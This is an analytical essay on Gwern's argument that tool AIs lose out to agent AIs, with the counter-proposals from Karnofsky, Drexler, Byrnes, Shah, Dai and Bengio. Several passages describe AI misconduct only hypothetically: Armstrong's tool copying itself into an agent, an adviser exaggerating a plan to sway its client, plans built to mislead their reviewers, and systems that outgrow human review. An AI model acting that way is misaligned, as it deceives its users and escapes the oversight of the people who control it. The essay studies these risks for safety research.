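# Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" and whether bounded AI can compete

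## Tool AI, task-directed AGI and the question the essay answers

A tool AI is an artificial intelligence system that computes an answer, reports it and leaves every action to people. An agent AI chooses actions and carries them out itself. The distinction entered the debate about AI safety in 2011 and 2012, with a proposal to get the benefits of very capable machines without giving them control over anything, by having them only advise people. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that this plan will fail because agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them in the marketplace.

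The question also applies to several safety proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. These proposals would deliberately limit what an AGI may do. "Bounded AI" covers both tools and these limited AGIs, from a pure adviser to an AGI that acts only on specific orders. A developer who accepts limits will probably have rivals who do not, and the question is whether the limited system can keep up with theirs. Whether it would be safe is a separate question, although safety took up most of the early discussion.

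### Karnofsky's proposal

On May 11, 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong (Gwern's page misdates it to May 2013). The essay assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. As Karnofsky understood the institute, it expected an AGI to have a utility function (a numerical score for how good an outcome is) and to reshape the world in whatever way raised the score. Karnofsky (2012) objected that ordinary software does not work like this.

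Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. He acknowledged that the software plans routes far better than he does, but it has no goal that it could advance by tricking him.

He then expressed the difference in two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D, and they differ at the next line.

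- The tool summarises the calculation for its user: what A is, what would probably happen along the way, which other actions also score well on P.
- The agent executes A.

If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can build either a tool or an agent, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on air, but it could also have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky expected AGI to run as a tool by default, though he was not highly confident that intelligence can always be separated into these steps.

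Karnofsky's tool takes its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting them, and people decide. He would perhaps allow it a few simple, safe ways to fetch data itself, and more freedom once experience had shown that people could skip some of the review. Much of Gwern's case depends on this restriction. Karnofsky had also heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun other teams. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against such people, but this does not address the incentive to build agents.

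A year earlier, Karnofsky had discussed a related worry by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn thought a system that only predicts the results of actions was inherently unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step toward some goal and carried out each answer. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Much of Gwern's later essay in effect argues that it is tempting, because people want to be at their destination without doing any driving.

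### Four systems and one request

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists tools alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns. Grace (2014) briefly summarizes the list in *Superintelligence 15*. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, covers what Bostrom calls a genie. Suppose someone asks each kind of system to find a drug for a disease.

- A tool AI returns a ranking. In Gwern's version of the example, programmers train a model on chemical structures labelled by whether they turned out to be useful drugs, and the model classifies new structures. Doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients.
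- An oracle is an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Its reply might be the same ranking. What may differ is the inside: Bostrom counts as an oracle either a tool without goals or a goal-pursuing agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Karnofsky had the goal-pursuing kind in mind when he insisted that his tool was no oracle.
- A task-directed AGI carries out an order of limited scope, using a bounded amount of effort and resources, and then waits for the next. It might design compounds, run the tests in an automated laboratory, ask its user before trying anything on people, and stop when it had a drug that met the agreed standard.
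- A sovereign acts on its own authority in pursuit of long-term goals. It would need no request. It might work on this disease or decide that another one mattered more, and it would carry on after the drug existed.

The boundaries between these types are blurry. Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is a fine one and that each type could more or less emulate the others. Grace suggests sorting systems by how far they pursue goals and by how much ongoing say people have in what they do. The second matters more for competition, because human involvement takes time and labour.

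A task-directed AGI is much less limited than a tool because it is allowed to act, and while it carries out an order it can run experiments and learn from the results. Only one part of Gwern's argument about systems that never act therefore applies here, which is the disadvantage of waiting for people. A task-directed AGI has to wait for a person to give each order, and perhaps to approve the plan, while a sovereign does not.

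The comments under the Arbital entry contain a long argument about how large that disadvantage is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared a genie with a system that usually predicts what order a person would give and follows its own prediction. He thought the genie would be "operating at an incredible disadvantage" because it needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision. The demand on people multiplies if those decisions require consulting other AI systems that also need human decisions. His opponent saw no computational disadvantage, compared with a sovereign, in a genie that describes its plan for people to check, carries it out with few side effects and then takes the next request. Neither had evidence that could settle the matter. Much must depend on how often the system has to stop. Grace points out that a daily check-in might barely slow the AI if it did an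 enormous number of tasks in between, but that it would be very slow if a person had to understand every internal allocation of resources.

### Two earlier arguments about tools and agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote its answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), which is mostly about safety. He argued that reporting the best action sounds harmless only as long as it is described in English. The system has to select what to tell the user, and programmers have to write a rule for selecting it. If the system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction. If the programmers then ask for plans that people will understand, or plans whose results people will call good, the system may find answers that satisfy the rule but mislead the user.

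Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software naturally makes suggestions and waits for a human to respond. Computers reallocate memory, cars change their fuel mix, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. We notice the small part of software that interacts with us and forget the rest. In most cases, he wrote, human advice "is either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit".

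This is the economic half of Gwern's argument, made four years earlier. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage about tools, one reader made a similar point, listing autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers and concluding that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." But such agents can still be bounded. An engine controller adjusts the fuel mix without anyone's approval and does almost nothing else, so by the definitions above it is both an agent and a bounded system. People have clearly been willing to give up approving each action. It is harder to infer from cars and memory chips whether they will also give up the limits on what the machine may do at all.

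*Tools want to become agents*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, has nearly the same title as Gwern's essay but makes a different argument. Armstrong imagines a tool that must find the best plan for some goal using only its owner's resources, such as money, energy and social power. The AI is itself one of those resources, possibly the most effective, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might copy the software into another design as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

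Armstrong's argument did not persuade every commenter. One observed that Google Maps, when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. Someone replying in the same discussion granted that it is easy to set up a toy case in which Armstrong's conclusion holds, but said the real question is how far that case generalises. Armstrong's argument requires a tool that can model itself and include itself in a plan, whereas Gwern's would apply even to a tool with no representation of itself.

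### What Gwern claims

Gwern argues that agents will be worth more money than tools because they do the thing people want done, without waiting for a human to choose or approve each action. He also argues that they will be more intelligent, because an algorithm that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and how to improve its own design. "Want" in the title is a figure of speech for outside pressure from customers, firms and armies, who keep replacing tools with agents whatever goes on inside the machine. He allows that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or even stop this in places, "but the pressure will always be there".

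In a footnote, Gwern disputes Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Google presumably experiments on its users constantly to raise usage and advertising revenue, and it collects data from roads where its directions have already changed the traffic. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent". This seems a fair description of the company and its software together, but it is less convincing for the route planner alone, because a person still does the driving.

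The index on Gwern's website, *‘AI safety’ tag*, dates the essay to 2016, but he kept revising it for years. The current version cites papers from 2022 and discusses GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Some of its evidence is therefore newer than the prediction it supports, which matters to anyone treating the essay as a forecast.

### Three meanings of "compete"

In the dispute over tools and agents, "compete" has at least three meanings, and a bounded AI might lose one kind of contest and win another. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how much people must spend to build and run it) and date (how soon it can exist). Most real contests mix all three in different proportions.

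Competing can mean winning customers over years. Kokotajlo describes a gradual economic takeover in which billions of AGI systems come to dominate the world economy over several decades, while no person, group or machine holds most of the power. The designs with the best combination of performance and cost prevail there, and being early matters little. Even a small handicap has time to affect the outcome, so this is the hardest setting for any system that must stop and ask.

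Competing can also mean keeping pace in AI research. A laboratory might sell very little and still matter if its systems help build their successors about as fast as its rivals' systems do. A limit that barely matters in ordinary business could be a serious disadvantage here, because the laboratory that improves its systems faster has better systems for building the next ones. Gwern's claim about intelligence bears on this contest more directly than his claim about markets does.

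Competing can also mean staying ahead long enough to finish one decisive task. The Arbital entry assumes that a task-directed AGI could keep enough power for a "pivotal act", a single large action meant to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. A system built for that doesn't need customers or the best available design, as long as it is good enough and early enough. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which the first AI project to pass a certain level of performance improves so quickly that it gains a decisive advantage. A rival that needs another 100 days loses, even if its system costs half as much and is twice as capable.

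## Theory: why Gwern expects systems that act to win

Gwern expects agents to beat tools partly because tools have to wait for people and agents can choose what to learn from. A third reason is that an agent can imitate a tool whenever acting would not help, so its extra options should never leave it worse off.

### Waiting for people

The argument about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose people take a share h of the total time and the AI takes the rest, 1 − h. If the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

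1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s becomes, this factor never exceeds 1/h. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which programs compete to place orders within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, h is 0.5 and even an infinitely fast algorithm only doubles the speed. (The same passage has a small slip. Eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by 11%, not 10%, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11.)

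Human work rarely takes up half of a job's time at first, but even a small share grows as the AI gets faster. For example, human review might start as one minute of a 100-minute job, with the AI working for the other 99.

| AI speed | AI time (min) | Total with review (min) | Speed-up | Review's share | Lead of an identical AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 99 | 100 | 1× | 1% | 1.01× |
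| 10× | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.2× | 9% | 1.1× |
| 100× | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50× | 50% | 2× |
| 1,000× | 0.099 | 1.099 | 91× | 91% | 11× |

The review takes as long as before, but it grows from a negligible share of the job to most of it because the rest of the work takes less time. Gwern therefore expects the pressure to remove people to grow as AI improves, to the point where a firm might accept an AI that is worse in other ways if it needs no overseer.

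The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the time one job takes. A firm that cares about how many jobs it finishes in a day can hire more reviewers to work in parallel. In the example, one reviewer can at first keep up with 99 AI systems, but when the systems run a thousand times faster, each needs about ten reviewers. The firm then faces higher wage costs instead of a delay, which may be easier or harder to bear. Gwern gives a military example of this problem. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that the workload is leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny.

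The law also limits the agent's advantage when something other than people is slow. If a drug trial takes three years and the committee that approves it takes a week, removing the committee saves less than 1% of the time. High-frequency trading is close to the worst case for human review because almost nothing else in the process takes long.

Amdahl's law doesn't account for mistakes. Suppose the AI in the table is 100 times faster than at the start, one job in a thousand goes badly wrong, and review catches every bad job. The unreviewed system finishes twice as many jobs, so it still earns more per minute as long as a bad job costs less than about 500 good ones earn. Above that, the reviewed system earns more. If a bad job costs more than about 1,000 good ones earn, the unreviewed system loses money on average, and a faster AI would increase the loss per minute.

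Gwern would dispute the assumption that review catches every bad job. He argues that overseers lose their skills as they rely on the machine, until they introduce more errors than they correct. He interprets the history of computer-assisted chess this way. He also points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and that human raters of GPT-3's and GPT-4's output easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong. The raters' failures seem to me stronger evidence, because accident counts leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

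### An agent can always choose to do nothing

Gwern's "trivial proof", which doesn't depend on facts about markets, is that an agent can restrict itself to reporting answers, so it can do everything a tool can do. The agent's best strategy therefore scores the same as the tool's if actions are useless, and can score higher if they help.

He attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to recoup the cost of exploring. Suppose an agent has to try an unfamiliar action 100 times, at $1 a time, to learn that it brings in an extra 50 cents per use. The agent must then use it 200 more times to break even. If the job ends before that, a tool that never experimented would have done better.

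The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to find their systems by training with limited resources, and a larger set of strategies takes more searching. Ten possible actions at each of five steps already give 100,000 sequences. Gwern acknowledges the difficulty, writing that "RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". In RL, or reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training adjusts it according to the rewards they earn. He concedes that systems with more freedom are harder to build, may need much more computing power to train, and may use data more or less efficiently overall. But he claims that they end up better, and that the gap probably widens as hardware and datasets grow. That is a forecast about what training can achieve with the resources available, and the set-inclusion argument doesn't support it.

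The proof also doesn't cover risk unless the score includes it. If the score is profit before accident costs, the agent with the highest profit may also have the most expensive accidents. Having more options can even be a disadvantage when other people respond to them. For example, a hospital might buy an advisory system precisely because the system can't change a prescription.

A tool also has a user who can carry out its recommendations. Together they can do much of what an agent can do, lacking mainly its speed and labour. To that extent, the proof adds little to the argument about delay. It also shows only that an agent need not do worse than a tool. Gwern allows that a reader might accept the proof and still think tools and agents are equally intelligent, so he needs a further argument that acting makes a system smarter.

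### Choosing what to learn from

That argument goes through five levels at which a system can make choices.

- Within a single computation, a neural network can concentrate on some parts of its input (a mechanism called attention), decide how long to keep computing, or look things up in an external memory.
- During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to use next and how far to adjust the network after each error.
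- In selecting data, a system can go beyond the examples it has and request the ones it would learn most from. A network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat needs more cats.
- In designing networks, a search algorithm can set the number of layers and other features that engineers would otherwise pick by hand.
- In the outside world, a system can run experiments or play games and learn from what happens, as the Go program AlphaGo did.

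Gwern explains the gains by noting that most data are redundant. A model learns almost nothing from another example of something it already predicts well, but it may learn a lot from an unfamiliar one. Data from experts lack examples of the stupidest mistakes because experts avoid them. He notes that Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human would play them. An agent that explores will encounter such strategies and learn how to respond.

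The clearest mathematical argument comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose an engineer is testing a component that survives every load below some threshold between 0 and 1 and breaks at every load above it. Locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 tests at random loads, because the tests have to fall that close together. An algorithm that chooses its tests can start at 0.5, then test at 0.25 if the component breaks or 0.75 if it survives. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests reduce it to 1/1,024.

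In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. For an error of one in a million, that is about a million random labels or 20 chosen ones. Gwern takes these rates from Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010), which also reports a comparable saving for more flexible models under certain statistical assumptions. But Settles calls the threshold problem a "simple, one-dimensional, noiseless, binary toy learning task", and his example with real documents shows a smaller gain. After 30 labels, a program sorting newsgroup posts about baseball from those about hockey reached 81% accuracy when it chose the posts and 73% when it received random ones.

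Choosing tests helps a great deal with refining a boundary but much less with finding something rare, so a slightly different problem can remove the advantage altogether. Suppose the component breaks only within a narrow band of vibration frequencies, one thousandth of the whole range wide. The band could be in any of 1,000 places, and a test outside it rules out only one of them. An algorithm needs about 500 tests for an even chance of finding the band, however cleverly it chooses. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), proved that such cases need on the order of 1/ε labels whatever the method, and that the same is true of straight-line boundaries in two dimensions. If the band covers a tenth of the range, though, about ten random tests will find it and halving will locate each edge, for roughly 30 tests in all.

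Noise causes a different problem. If components vary, one of them may break at a load that most would survive, and a single misleading result early on sends the halving procedure into the wrong half of the range for good. Repeating tests helps, but it uses up the tests that halving saved. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) gives a limit for the hardest cases among data on which even the best available rule is wrong a fraction η of the time. An algorithm that chooses which examples to label needs at least about dη²/ε² labels, where d measures how flexible the model is and ε is the permitted error beyond η. If the examples are chosen at random, the figure is dη/ε². With η at 10%, choosing therefore cuts the number of labels by at most a factor of about ten, and demanding more accuracy does not increase the saving.

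The threshold problem itself becomes hard in this setting. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that finding a threshold rule with an error within a factor of 1 + ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, even when the algorithm chooses which examples to label. The proof treats labels as tosses of a coin that may be very slightly biased, and it takes many tosses to find out which way the coin leans.

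Other theorems support Gwern's view. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proved that, without noise, any method that learns from random labels can be converted into one that chooses which labels to request and eventually needs fewer, for a very broad class of problems. Hanneke and Yang (2015) also found an eventual advantage under a standard model of noise. Even Dasgupta's hard cases look less hopeless if we separate finding an accurate rule from guaranteeing that it is accurate, as Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) do in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*. If a component never breaks at any frequency, an algorithm can guess so at once and be right, but it would need a great many tests to confirm that there is no narrow band of frequencies where the component breaks.

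Theory supports Gwern on the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. "Eventually" means once the permitted error is small enough, which may be far beyond the accuracy anyone needs. The theorems also cover only the number of labels, not the amount of computation. Settles observed in 2010 that most of the positive results relied on impractical algorithms, and Dasgupta describes his own general method as "hopelessly intractable".

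### What counts as an action

In most of this research, the "action" is a request for a person to label something. Karnofsky allowed his tool to make such requests, and ten well-chosen requests are less work for people than 1,000 random ones. But each choice depends on the last result, so they must be run one at a time. If a test takes a day and the laboratory can run any number at once, 1,000 random tests take one day, while ten chosen tests take ten days. Requiring human approval at every step would add to the delay.

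Gwern uses "action" for everything from adjusting a learning rate (how far training changes a network after each error) to firing a missile. By the definition Karnofsky started from, a system that adjusts its own learning rate and then reports an answer is still a tool, because it leaves every decision about the world to people. So is a network that uses attention, or one whose layers were chosen by a search algorithm. Gwern's case against systems that learn passively from a fixed data set is strong, but a developer could get most of the gains he lists and still build something that only gives advice.

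Gwern anticipates part of this objection. He argues that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that the more of them a system can model and control, the more it can do. For example, a network that can search the web for informative pictures will learn better than one restricted to its own collection. This may well be right, but a developer can still stop at one of the layers. How much that limits the system depends on whether the information it lacks is already in the data. If it is, better training may extract it; otherwise, a person or a system has to run an experiment to get it.

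Even then the system's freedom can be narrow. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that chose and physically carried out experiments on yeast metabolism. Its experiments cost a hundredth as much as randomly generated ones, and a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment available. It didn't need approval for each step, but it could only combine yeast mutants with growth media. One of Gwern's own examples also suggests that a little freedom can provide much of the benefit. Joining the shorter of two queues, instead of one picked at random, greatly reduces the longest expected wait, while choosing among three or more adds comparatively little.

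In a LessWrong discussion, a high-frequency trader agreed with Gwern's essay but thought its claims were not very strong, since choosing training examples is very far from full autonomy. The trader wrote that trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, and that firms tightly constrain what they can do. Another commenter replied that trading may be a special case because narrow software can do the whole job, whereas people may not be able to specify the right constraints for more complicated work, such as management.

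## Theory: the case that bounded systems can still compete

Gwern's case is strongest against a tool that works alone, learns only from fixed data and has to keep up with its rivals indefinitely. A bounded system could instead be one of many specialised systems, improve with people's help, act on its own for short periods, or need to stay ahead only long enough to finish one job.

### Many services instead of one agent

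In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of task-focused systems could provide whatever people would want from a general agent. He called this model comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents, another design engines and a third test the designs. The collection is general because some services develop new ones, so no single system needs every ability.

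Drexler's bounded services can be agents rather than tools, even agents trained by reinforcement learning, as long as their tasks have limits. His proposal therefore keeps much of what Gwern expects systems to gain by acting. In Drexler's example of engineering design, one component discusses with the customer what to build, another turns the answer into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score designs. No component has the job of improving itself or optimising the state of the world. People stay involved because finding out what the customer wants is part of the work.

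Buyers care about results, such as a car ride or a proved theorem, and Drexler saw no result that only a self-modifying AGI could deliver. One reader later objected that some buyers just want money. An agent that could earn it by any means, with almost no supervision, would be very valuable to its owner even if services could produce all the same goods.

Drexler accepts that the need for speed will force people out of what he calls tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions guide action over months or years, so the quality of the choice matters more than a delay of hours or days. A slow decision can also provide for fast reactions. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but that strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler adds that if an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest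 excellent options, and a leader short of time could scan a list of them and pick one.

This works well as long as the world moves at roughly its present pace. If AI systems can carry out a year's plan in a week, people must either choose a new strategy every week or let the systems choose it. An army also has to consider that its enemy might automate slightly more than it does. Both sides can reason this way, and each increase in automation turns another strategic decision into a tactical one.

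People who keep the final choice might also make it badly. Suppose an AI adviser considers two plans. Plan A would earn the client $10 million, but there is only a 20% chance that the client will agree to it. Plan B would earn $6 million and has a 90% chance. An adviser trained to maximise actual earnings recommends B, which is worth $5.4 million on average against $2 million for A, and it can raise that average by exaggerating B's merits. Drexler's remedy is to score each plan on what it would earn *if adopted*. The adviser then recommends A, and manipulating the client would not improve its score. But he concedes that developers who compete for users have an incentive to offer the most appealing advice, even when it is harmful. An honest adviser could therefore lose customers to a flattering one, even if both only give advice.

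Drexler also does not expect AI services to prevent people from building agents. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and thinks good enough services would make such agents easier to build. He thought people would probably build them unless somebody actively prevented it, though he attributed this to the widespread dream of AGI and considered the economic and military incentives weak. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he conceded that language models had shown that a single system can perform a very broad range of tasks, which significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated to build. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than a well-organised set of services.

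### Self-improvement with people in the loop

An AI can get better without rewriting itself. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, replied to Gwern in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) that people could ask an oracle how to build a more powerful oracle, make the changes themselves and then ask its successor the same question. They could also ask an oracle how to design a safe agent. Byrnes offered the post with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that it had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

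An earlier post by Byrnes, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, describes what he had in mind. The oracle would learn by predicting missing parts of text and video, without reinforcement learning, and would have no concept of itself. To find a treatment for cancer, people would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, and then try the treatment it described. To improve the oracle, they would describe it in the third person and ask how scientists might make that type of system better. One commenter agreed that such an oracle would be safe but said nobody had any idea how to build one.

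Byrnes's procedure lets an oracle benefit from self-improvement, which Gwern counted among the advantages of agents, but people must do some of the work in every cycle, and the delays compound. Suppose each research cycle makes a system 10% better by some measure. With a cycle every ten days, the system completes 36 in a year and ends up about 31 times as good. If people add one day to each cycle, it completes 33 and ends up about 23 times as good, a quarter lower than without the delay.

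Drexler answers that people can leave the research cycle and still oversee it. He distinguishes participation, where people do part of the research and may delay it, from guidance and monitoring, which don't have to interrupt it. People guide the research by setting objectives and judging results. They monitor it by tracking, for example, how it uses its resources and what the new components can do, so that they can step in. He also separates basic research on algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world directly, from the applications built on it.

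Whether this avoids the delay depends on how quickly people can find a problem. If they take a month to discover that a new training method is dangerous, a system with ten-day cycles has already built three generations on top of it. They can discard those generations and lose a month of work, or they can make each cycle wait for inspection, which makes them participants again rather than monitors. Drexler explicitly leaves open what the monitors would need to look for.

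People may also speed up research, as long as they can do things the AI can't. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue for building AI that does research with people, from first ideas to experiments. They expect this to reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than trying to build self-improving AI, which may take time to achieve fully.

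That advantage may be temporary. In the discussion under the Arbital entry on task-directed AGI, Christiano argued that people would have nothing to contribute to an AI that exceeded them at everything, including reasoning about other people. His opponent agreed that people working with early systems would contribute abilities. But he thought people would also have to supply direction, because an AI can be excellent at answering well-defined questions and still have no acceptable way of deciding which goals to pursue. Even if the opponent is right, a reckless rival could do without that direction.

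Byrnes's other arguments concern agreements more than performance. However capable a safe AGI becomes, he wrote, a version with fewer restraints will probably be more effective, so at some point people will have to agree to stop, and he thought oracles were a good place to do so. They could already provide much of the benefit of AGI. A rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestrained agent than to do the same with an agent that merely asks permission. Inspectors could also check a rule that AGIs may only display pixels on a screen. A commenter doubted that such a rule would hold, because a company about to gain an advantage would insist that its latest upgrade was still narrow AI. Byrnes also concedes much of Gwern's claim, since nobody would need an agreement if oracles could win without one.

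### Acting without long-term goals

Developers may not need to go as far as building an oracle, which takes no actions at all. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that a system can act in the world without pursuing long-term goals of its own. People want to achieve things, so a person and an AI together will pursue goals, but the AI's part in this can be small. In his example, a person decides each day what the system should do, and the system plans and acts only for that day. Shah thought such a system could be extremely powerful, but said that very powerful optimisation over a single day was probably unsafe.

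The competitive appeal is the same one Grace saw in daily check-ins. The person makes 365 choices a year, whether the system does a day or a decade of human labour between check-ins.

However, a system that cares only about today's task has no reason to invest in later ones. Suppose it could spend three days building software that would halve the time of every later task. Its user would have to notice the opportunity and order the software, whereas an agent with a longer horizon would find the opportunity itself. Users may miss many such investments once the system understands the work much better than they do. Shah acknowledged that when an AI is far more intelligent than its user, it is probably best to delegate most or all decisions to it.

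He also took seriously the argument that pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance. A system that only imitates people would be unlikely to find move 37, the surprising move AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The alternatives he suggested included systems that learn to reason as people do and then reason for longer, and systems that ask their user when an order could mean very different things.

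One participant in the discussion of Shah's argument suggested that pressure could also come from cooperation between groups. Several groups could build a single agent and verify that its goals combined their own, which might let them cooperate more efficiently than people who have to keep negotiating. Outsiders might then have to hand control to such an agent to compete, even if their own systems did each separate task just as well.

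### One decisive task

A developer planning a pivotal act has to succeed only once, and can accept handicaps that would ruin a company over decades. Arbital's *Pivotal act* originally defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It adds that by late 2021 researchers used the term for events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or greatly improve the odds. Curing cancer doesn't count, because other developers could still build a catastrophic AI. Using a limited AGI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed would count. In one month, each researcher would have over 800 years to work on making AI safe.

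Such a task doesn't require the all-out self-improvement that a sovereign would presumably pursue, but it may still take a lot of ability. Arbital gives Google Maps as an example of an AI that is absolutely safe but useless for any pivotal act.

In a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched a best case in which only a few groups have AGI for three months to two years. During that time, one of them has to use it to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. As a stand-in for the real act, he proposed tiny self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He said he had a different and safer act in mind, but that it was also politically unacceptable at the time.

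Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested using the AGI to work out how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky replied that this would require more dangerous abilities, such as writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. They also disagreed about how far developers can limit a capable system's abilities. Ngo thought training could produce an AI far better than people at proving theorems but without goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered by analogy that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones. If he is right, developers will have to limit what the AI does, because its abilities will be broad anyway.

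The timing can be written as a condition, which is this author's own illustration and not Yudkowsky's:

d + kT ≤ L

L is the developer's lead, the time between the day it could have an unbounded AGI and the day a rival will have a dangerous one. T is the time an unbounded AGI would need for the decisive task. The limits delay completion of the system by d and make the system k times slower at the task.

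Suppose the lead is six months, an unbounded system would take two months to do the task, and the limits double that time. The plan works if the bounded system is ready on day one, because it finishes after four months, but fails if the system takes three extra months to build, because it then finishes after seven. That delay reduces the slowdown the developer could tolerate from three times as long as an unbounded system to one and a half times.

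The result depends heavily on where the lead falls in Yudkowsky's range. If the lead is two years, the same system could be 20 months late and still succeed, but if it is three months, the system would fail even if it were ready at once. The condition also treats the lead as fixed, but a rival that suspects someone plans to stop it has a reason to hurry. And a laboratory that accepted similar limits on the AI doing its research may start with much of its lead already gone.

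Wei Dai's *AI Safety “Success Stories”* (2019) compares this plan with other ways safety research might lead to a good outcome. The ratings below are Dai's judgements.

| Plan | Lead needed over competing AI | Can it lose capability to safety measures? | Needs strong global coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal tool: an oracle or task-directed AGI performs one decisive act | High | Yes | No |
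| Corrigible contender: an AGI follows its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AGIs | None | No | No |
| Research assistant: AI helps a leading project extend its lead | Low | Some | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver: limited AI provides benefits while world powers hold back stronger AI | None | Yes | Yes |

A pivotal tool can be less capable than an unrestricted AGI because its developer starts far ahead, while a contender starts with no lead and can't give up any capability. Dai left Drexler's services out of the comparison because they were hard to picture clearly enough as a success story. Dai found the research assistant particularly attractive as a step toward one of the other plans, since it needs only a small lead, but wasn't sure this conclusion was justified.

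Dai was also confused about what happens after a pivotal act. Fully solving AI safety might take years or decades more, and it isn't clear how to keep the world safe in the meantime. A temporary advantage is enough only if the act's effects last until someone has a permanent solution. If rivals return before then, the developer needs another lead.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, led by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, is the most prominent current attempt to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent. His group published the design in 2025, and that year he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how the system should work and makes the mathematical case for its safety.

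First, software sorts the training data into facts and reports of what people said. "The Earth is flat" becomes "someone claimed that the Earth is flat", which the system must explain without treating the claim as true. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the data and any context the user supplies. It can answer immediately, or first generate intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and average over them. Separate code withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

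Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning that would give it preferences about the future, and therefore one of the main ways Gwern expects agents to become more intelligent. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. To do serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in training directly encourages.

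The proof concerns safety. Whether the Predictor can match rival systems' performance depends on separate assumptions about how well a network can learn the required probabilities and what its statements mean. The paper gives requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims, but not a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, a very accurate predictor could be less useful than an agent that costs the same to train.

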